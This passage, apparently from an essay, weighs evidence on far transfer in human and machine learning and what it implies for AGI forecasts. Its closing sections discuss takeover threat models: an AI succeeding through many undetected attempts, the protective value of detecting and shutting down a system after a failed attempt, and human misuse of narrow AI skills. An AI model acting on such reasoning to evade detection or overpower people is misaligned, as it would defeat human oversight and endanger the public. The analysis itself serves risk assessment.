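| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The last column is the most informative because any new activity can raise scores by exciting people or making them expect to improve. The benefit of music and working-memory training almost disappeared when the comparison group also had a new activity. But memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations whether or not the comparison group had a new activity, so near transfer did occur.

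Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants, including adults and older people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12, but it fell to 0.00 when they used only studies with active comparison groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no sign that some kinds of training work better than others.

Individual studies still disagree, but chance alone would make them disagree even if the true effect were zero. Gobet and Sala simulated 30 studies of about 40 people each. The true correlation was 0.33 in all of them, but chance produced results from −0.10 to 0.56. Someone who didn't know that the differences were due to chance could easily invent reasons why the "successful" studies had succeeded.

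The strongest challenge concerns music. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalyzed Sala and Gobet's data and found that the original analysis had left out near-transfer effects for the music groups but not for the comparison groups, which made music look worse. Their own estimate of music's effect was 0.234. *Cognitive enrichment through art* describes another meta-analysis, limited to children learning an instrument, which found a gain of 0.26 in cognitive skills and schoolwork. Literacy and short-term memory improved but general intelligence and mathematics did not, so music may help with some other skills without making children more intelligent in general.

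Researchers also disagree about whether playing video games improves cognition. *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (2017) found no evidence that it does. *Meta-analysis of action video game impact on perceptual, attentional, and cognitive skills* (Bediou et al., 2018) concluded that action games have some positive effects. *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training* also found gains after correcting for publication bias, but warned that the bias was so strong that the correction might have missed some of it.

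The largest recent analysis of video games and cognitive ability, from 2026, covers 133 studies and 14,245 people. EMJ's *Video Games Linked to Modest Gains in Cognitive Ability* reports a correlation of 0.22 between gaming and cognitive ability in comparisons of different groups of people, but only 0.088 in controlled trials. The trial result equals about 0.18 standard deviations, or less than 3 IQ points. *Video games might offer a small boost to memory and mental skills* (Petrova, 2026) reports that memory was the only specific skill to improve in the trials. Some of the trials' control groups only rested, which could have inflated the effect, although Gobet and Sala found no placebo effect in earlier studies of video games.

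How well memory training transfers might depend on the kind of task people practise. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, compared *span* training, where people repeat back a list, with *updating* training, where people keep replacing old items with new ones. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.176 standard deviations, but span training improved updating by only 0.048, which could be due to chance. On tests of other abilities, such as reasoning and mathematics, updating training improved performance by 0.120 and span training by 0.008.

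Thorndike and Woodworth's theory doesn't predict this difference, since the two tasks share the same elements whichever one people train on. Fu and colleagues suggest that practice at a demanding task also trains what an easier one requires. However, the difference between the two kinds of training narrowly missed statistical significance. Studies could also qualify without an active comparison group, and the 0.120 equals Gobet and Sala's average before they restricted and corrected the data.

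A single trial can also create the appearance of far transfer. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* found an immediate effect of 0.23 in people with mild cognitive impairment, but the effect dropped to zero when the researchers left out one study.

### Why abilities go together without transfer

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, and stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. But teaching children chess or music has small effects, and the effects are smaller in better studies. Sala and Gobet think it more likely that able people are drawn to these activities and do well at them than that the activities make people more able.

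Scores on nearly all mental tests are correlated. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number, the general factor or *g*. These correlations don't show that *g* is a single ability that any hard practice would improve.

The correlations between test scores don't require a single ability that every test draws on. Suppose each test draws equally on ten independent abilities, any two tests share four of them, and no ability contributes to every test. Scores on any two tests will still have a correlation of 4/10 = 0.4. If someone practices one test by learning a trick for remembering digits, their score on that test rises and their score on the other stays the same.

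Abilities can also correlate because they share a cause. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines, but upgrading the brakes doesn't improve the engine. Similarly, health, genes and schooling could make one person better than another at many tests. Thorndike and Woodworth had already warned that inborn capacities could produce a correlation without any transfer.

Detterman (1982), in *Does "g" Exist?*, argued that any complex system with interrelated parts will produce something like the general factor, *g*. This factor can indicate how efficiently the system works without explaining how it works. Similarly, newer AI models often do better on many benchmarks at once, which could be because skills transfer or because developers improved the training for all of those benchmarks.

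### Schooling and faster later learning

Training in most of these experiments was brief, with a median of about seven hours in the studies that Fu and colleagues collected. School lasts much longer and covers far more, so it is a better test of what broad experience can do.

In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises intelligence scores by roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the method used to estimate it. Comparisons of people who had similar scores earlier in life but different amounts of schooling gave about 1 point. Studies of changes in the law that kept children in school longer gave about 2 points, and comparisons of children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school gave about 5.

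The changes in the law are especially good evidence because the children didn't choose to stay in school. A gain of 2 points is only about 0.13 standard deviations, but it comes from a single year, and people spend many years in school. It is less clear that the gain is far transfer, because schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and how to sit a test, all of which can help directly with an intelligence test.

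John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that standard experiments test for transfer in the wrong way. These experiments usually give people a new problem to solve alone, with no chance to look anything up or learn from mistakes. Bransford and Schwartz thought earlier learning often helps people learn the next thing faster, and called this *preparation for future learning*.

In one example, college students and fifth graders wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans, so a standard test would suggest that years of education had not helped. But the college students asked better questions about what they needed to know. They asked about the eagles' ecosystem, while the children mostly asked about eagles themselves, such as what they eat. Education may have helped the college students work out what to learn, though they differ from fifth graders in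 much more than schooling.

An experiment the two published in 1998 is better evidence. Some students analyzed data from psychology experiments, and others summarized a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture, and those who had analyzed the data were better at predicting the results of a new experiment. But students who analyzed the data and never heard the lecture did poorly, so a test before the lecture would not have shown the benefit.

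AI researchers make the same distinction when they separate an agent's head start on a new task from the time it needs to reach a set score. Most psychology experiments measure the head start. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged in 1901 that they had tested the effect of training on ability, "not on the ability to improve". A person who learned nothing directly useful from Pong might still learn Pac-Man faster, and a test that allowed no practice on Pac-Man would not detect this.

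### What people bring to a video game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence about games. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They then changed what players could recognize, but kept the underlying game and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

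| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain colored blocks instead of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Extra blocks everywhere, hiding which ones matter | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
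| All these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, people explored almost at random and died 40 times on average. So many dropped out that the researchers had to raise the pay to encourage people to finish, which means the 20-minute figure probably understates how hard this version was.

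The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that a spike is dangerous helped less than assuming that things which stand out are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Infants have a basic notion of objects by about two months and begin to group similar things at three to five months, long before they can recognize objects quickly. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge children acquire earliest was also the most important in the game. Some of this knowledge may be inborn, so using it isn't necessarily transfer from anything a child learned.

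Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Removing the cues should have little effect on a learning agent that started without this knowledge. The main game was too hard for the agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a simpler version. New textures increased the time people needed from just under one minute to two, but the agent took about 4 million actions with either set. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network, like those of most Atari agents, has a built-in assumption that they do.

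At least part of a person's advantage over an untrained network in a new game therefore comes from this earlier knowledge, which the human testers in ARC-AGI-3 also had. It is fairer to compare people with a network that has already learned from text, pictures and other games.

But visual knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed roughly 1,300 times as many. With the new textures, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 600 times as many. In the main game, hiding all the visual cues made people 11 times slower, also far less than the 1,300-fold difference. People still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When the researchers turned gravity sideways or reversed the keys, players took about 3 minutes instead of 1.8. The human brain may also learn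 more from each attempt, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the knowledge people still had.

### Which version of the claim survives

The strong version of the necessity claim is that a general intelligence must be able to use one skill it has mastered to get better at a very different one. Few people can do this reliably. Chess lessons don't seem to improve mathematics much, and memory exercises improve reasoning little or not at all. An AGI that matched people would not need to do better, so an agent whose training on Pong doesn't help it learn Pac-Man is more like a person than that popular example suggests.

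Supporters of the strong version could reply that some of the best human thinking depends on far transfer, even if it is rare. Gick and Holyoak mention comparing the atom to a solar system and blood circulation to a system of pipes and pumps. An AI that could never make such connections would lack part of the range of human thought. That is a good reason to include far transfer among the abilities of a complete AGI, but it doesn't make far transfer necessary for learning ordinary jobs, which people learn without brilliant analogies.

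The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a system needs broad prior knowledge to learn new tasks as quickly as people do. People are much slower at a game when they can't use what they know about objects, and the right preparation can help them learn more from a later lesson even when it has no immediate benefit. This is a practical requirement, and a machine could meet it in different ways. People may get some of their prior knowledge from evolution, and they get much of the rest from childhood and school. A machine could get it from its designers or from broad pretraining, without first mastering one skill and carrying it over to another.

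## What missing transfer would imply for AGI forecasts and catastrophic risk

Suppose AI systems are bad at carrying skills from one task to another. Some people infer that AGI must be far off, and some infer that AI can't cause a catastrophe any time soon. These conclusions need separate arguments, because a machine could be decades from the full range of human abilities and still do enormous harm with the ones it has.

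### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

In late 2025, the skeptic who compared AlphaStar's practice with a human professional's put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1 percent. He added that his best guess might be below 0.01 percent. His definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must match people in how few examples it needs, how reliably it works, how well it adapts to new problems and how good its ideas are. He reached the forecast roughly as follows:

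1. General intelligence requires fast learning from little data, and AI learns thousands of times more slowly than people do.
2. More data and computing power can't make up the difference. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
3. Even where text is plentiful, language models hardly generalize beyond it. He knew of no case in which one had produced a correct new idea in any scientific, technical or medical field.
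4. AGI therefore needs a new kind of AI, and discovering and developing it would almost certainly take more than seven years.

One reader objected to the last step, pointing out that large language models had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to gold-medal mathematics in seven years. The skeptic replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, but a forecast this low assumes that seven years would almost never be enough, and a single case can't establish that.

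A probability below 0.1 percent also leaves very little room for a mistake in the argument. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that all four steps hold, and would give AGI by 2032 a 10 percent chance if any of them fails. The overall chance is then at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent, five times the skeptic's limit. To get below the limit, that person would have to be more than 99 percent sure that all four steps hold.

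### The missing new idea

The claim about new ideas was the easiest to check, and it failed within months. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, and only occasionally solved a lesser-known open problem. Then in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, human researchers adapted the proof's core technique to disprove another major conjecture. A proof found by luck through blind search would seldom give people a technique they could reuse, so this is good evidence that the proof contained a new idea.

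Many more results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Alpöge's account, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work toward the real problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and suggested, among other things, how long a crucial chain of constructions should be. The skeptic's claim would hold only if Claude had contributed none of the ideas.

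The models' results do not seem to come just from finding counterexamples quickly, which might take more patience than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 of 372, in a collection that OpenAI released in October.

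The same collection contains something that looks very much like far transfer. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems used this trick, and that the problems "could not be farther apart". But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders usually can't check whether the model got a hint. A hint could matter, because most people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments failed to notice a useful analogy unless someone pointed it out. There was also no comparison with a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on Sauer's papers.

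The skeptic had taken the lack of new ideas as a sign of a fundamental defect that even a million times more data and computing power might not fix. At about the same time, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures. Both had seen the same weak results, but Tao gave more weight to how fast they were improving. The skeptic had also said language models were sure to fail at a newly released video game, a few months before the models began to master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

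His claim that scaling was running out held up somewhat better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi describes OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining. The models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The skeptic was therefore right about the years he had seen but didn't foresee the following year's gains, unless, as Ord suspects, this pattern is an artifact of measurement. The later gains may also come from using computing power more efficiently, in which case they don't test Ord's estimate of the electricity that scaling needs.

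### What the results leave standing

Mathematics suits AI well because it has a huge written record and a program can check formal proofs, so a model can practice on many problems without waiting for a person to judge its answers. Therapy and negotiation have no such automatic check, and there are few recordings of them to learn from. The skeptic's point about learning from little data therefore still holds, at least for work of this kind. The proofs show that a model can have new ideas after an enormous amount of training, but not whether it could after only a little.

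His point about changing tasks also still holds. As djbinder notes, opponents in *StarCraft II* or in business change their strategies, while a theorem stays proven.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this caution. It found faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, a set-up that developers had not focused on in recent training. If gains in the practiced areas carried over strongly, progress on WeirdML V2 should have sped up too. However, the data for that comparison are limited because they cover only about a year before training methods changed.

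These points are good reasons to doubt that AGI, as the skeptic defines it, is imminent. But they don't justify his 0.1 percent estimate, because one of the main arguments for that number failed so soon after he published it.

### How much a jump in learning speed should move a forecast

If slow learning is a reason to expect AGI later, a sudden gain in learning speed should be a reason to expect it sooner. In late 2021, Paul Christiano argued over such a case with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. EfficientZero, a new program, learned an Atari game from about two hours of play, and its median score was about 2.8 times the previous record for that amount of practice. Yudkowsky thought this ratio meant little. He wanted to know how much more practice earlier programs would have needed to match the score, and gwern estimated that an efficient version of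 MuZero would have needed about four times as much.

Yudkowsky at first thought the jump refuted Paul Christiano's view of AI progress. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects progress to come in modest steps wherever many people are working on something valuable. Christiano replied that few people had worked on this benchmark and that it had almost no economic importance. Combining two existing methods was also an obvious way to beat the record. He roughly guessed that learning speed had improved fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold in successive years, so another large gain was not very surprising.

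He also complained that people forget the years in which nothing dramatic happens. Suppose a jump like this has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year on his view and a 30 percent chance on Yudkowsky's. A jump would then triple the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Each year without one would multiply those odds by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, so four such years would bring them nearly back to where they started (3 × 0.78⁴ ≈ 1.1).

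Christiano's guesses matter to the skeptic's forecast because they imply a 32-fold gain (4 × 2 × 4) in sample efficiency in three years. At that pace, a 2,500-fold gap between AI and people would close in under seven years. But there is no good reason to extend the trend that far, and Christiano considered this way of mastering a game "totally unrelated to the way in which humans learn such games quickly". EfficientZero learned every game from scratch, so its achievement was in sample efficiency, not transfer.

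Christiano said he would have been really surprised if the method had proved crucial for controlling robots. That seems like the right test, so a faster way to learn Atari should move a forecast of AGI only a little until it also speeds up learning on other tasks. Yudkowsky's remaining worry was that AGI might come from a neglected field, where sudden jumps are more likely. If he is right, poor performance today is less reassuring about next year.

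### From more tasks to new kinds of task

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi complains that people who forecast early AGI see AI performing many new tasks and conclude, without justifying the step, that it will soon perform truly novel ones. He argues that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do a great deal that the model can't. His opponent Abram, who put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50 percent, agrees that models are bad at novel tasks and need far too much data, but doubts that either weakness is permanent. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, and the models reached about the level of GPT-2.

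Abram illustrated the weakness with a model that explained a branch of mathematics well but made basic mistakes when his questions departed from the textbook. The proofs of 2026 have made that example obsolete. Tsvi's question still applies, because success at one kind of novel task doesn't necessarily extend to others.

Many forecasters rely on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, so a model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours has a four-hour horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to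 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, reaching 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 20-hour horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 46 hours.

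METR's time horizons don't measure transfer, because METR doesn't compare a model that has done one task first with a copy that hasn't. A long task also isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Converting a large program from one language to another, for example, may take a person weeks of repetitive work. Horizons could therefore keep doubling because models transfer skills better or because developers train them on more tasks like those in the test. Sorting the tasks by how closely they resemble the training data would help to separate these explanations, but outsiders rarely know what the data contain.

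Performance on less tidy work is weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. That is rapid improvement, but the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time is still a few hours rather than 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that the popular charts overstate what AI can do in real work, partly because tests that a program can grade leave out the messy parts of a job.

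### Whether a catastrophe requires transfer

The skeptic thinks only AGI in his demanding sense could take over the world by cunning. He argues that people would resist and change their defenses, so the system would keep facing situations nobody had trained it for. If it couldn't use its old skills in new circumstances, it would soon get stuck. Some top *StarCraft II* players believe this happened to AlphaStar. Each region has only about 200 players at the highest rank, so they met the program repeatedly and learned to exploit its weaknesses. The skeptic expects such a program to do well in a best-of-five match but to lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month.

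However, a single attempt may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen succeeds the first time, whatever the defenders learn from it will come too late to help the victims.

A system that adapts poorly can still succeed if it can try many times. Suppose a plan runs into ten unforeseen problems and the system has an even chance of solving each. The plan then has about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding (0.5¹⁰). If the system can make 1,000 independent attempts without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62 percent. If people shut it down after the first failure, the chance stays at 0.1 percent. Poor adaptability therefore protects people much better when they can detect a failed attempt and prevent the next one.

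The AI also doesn't have to supply all the skills needed to cause a catastrophe. A terrorist who wants a biological weapon may need expert help with only a few laboratory steps and be able to handle unexpected problems outside the lab without help. An AI that excels at those steps would be just as dangerous in that person's hands whether or not it could also play Pac-Man well. The same is true of a collection of specialized AIs of the kind Drexler describes, if someone with bad intentions directs it.

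The reassuring argument is weaker if we treat generality as a matter of degree. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that generality "admits of degrees". It compares Alice, who memorizes routes through a new town, with Beth, who learns the map. Alice is lost when she needs to go somewhere new, while Beth can find her way and might even use what she knows to lay out another town. Most systems fall somewhere between the two. A system that can handle surprises in a computer network but not in a kitchen may be general enough for a cyberattack.

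The book's website also advises judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. The skeptic could accept that test, but he would disagree about where current systems fall on the scale and at what point on it the danger begins.

### Building the missing abilities

Abram expects superintelligence soon mainly because AI that becomes good enough at AI research can speed up the work on its remaining weaknesses. It doesn't have to be good at everything first, since other abilities can catch up later. Developers can also keep trying after each failure. Under this argument, poor transfer would be one more problem for the automated researchers to solve.

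The skeptic has a direct answer, which is that research is among the most changeable of all occupations, so an AI that can't adapt can't do it. OpenAI's figures fit neither side perfectly. They show agents succeeding at very different rates on jobs within the same company:

| Kind of research task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
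| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same research. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people, although one pretraining researcher credited an agent with important suggestions.

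A person who could monitor a training run well would probably need little help to launch one, so the gap between 79 percent for monitoring and 35 percent for launching looks like poor transfer between related tasks. It could also mean that launching is harder, or that monitoring is easier to practice. Only a comparison of agents with and without training in monitoring could settle which explanation is right.

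Uneven skill can still speed up research considerably. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, but the tenth left to people would limit the speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects such bottlenecks and shortages of computing power, and that its agents rarely did high-level planning. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

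Some evidence suggests that a twofold speedup has already happened. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly judge the estimate.

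The report changed several forecasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Christiano, whose views EfficientZero had barely changed, now sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this view is extreme even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the danger in a few years rather than a few months.

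These forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research, and hardly at all on success at unfamiliar games. Transfer may still matter because of what forecasters call *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. A good researcher seems to develop it on earlier projects and apply it to new ones, which is transfer. If AI can't acquire taste that way, people will remain the bottleneck. Yudkowsky, however, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Developers would then train research ability directly, without relying on transfer from other tasks.

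### Which arguments depend on transfer

The arguments differ a good deal in how much they need:

| Argument | Does it depend on transfer? |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2032 is almost impossible because AI generalizes badly | Yes, and transfer must also stay poor |
| AI will complete ever longer software tasks with checkable answers | No, since more training on similar tasks could be enough |
| The same trend will soon extend to all human work | Yes, unless developers train AI separately for each kind of work |
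| AI will soon automate AI research | Only if research taste has to come from other experience |
| A person could use one strong AI skill to cause mass harm | No |
| An AI could take over despite long resistance | Yes, unless it can build the abilities it lacks |

If a company's best model failed badly at unfamiliar games, that would be some reason to doubt that the model could outwit people for months, but no reason to think it harmless in the hands of a skilled attacker.
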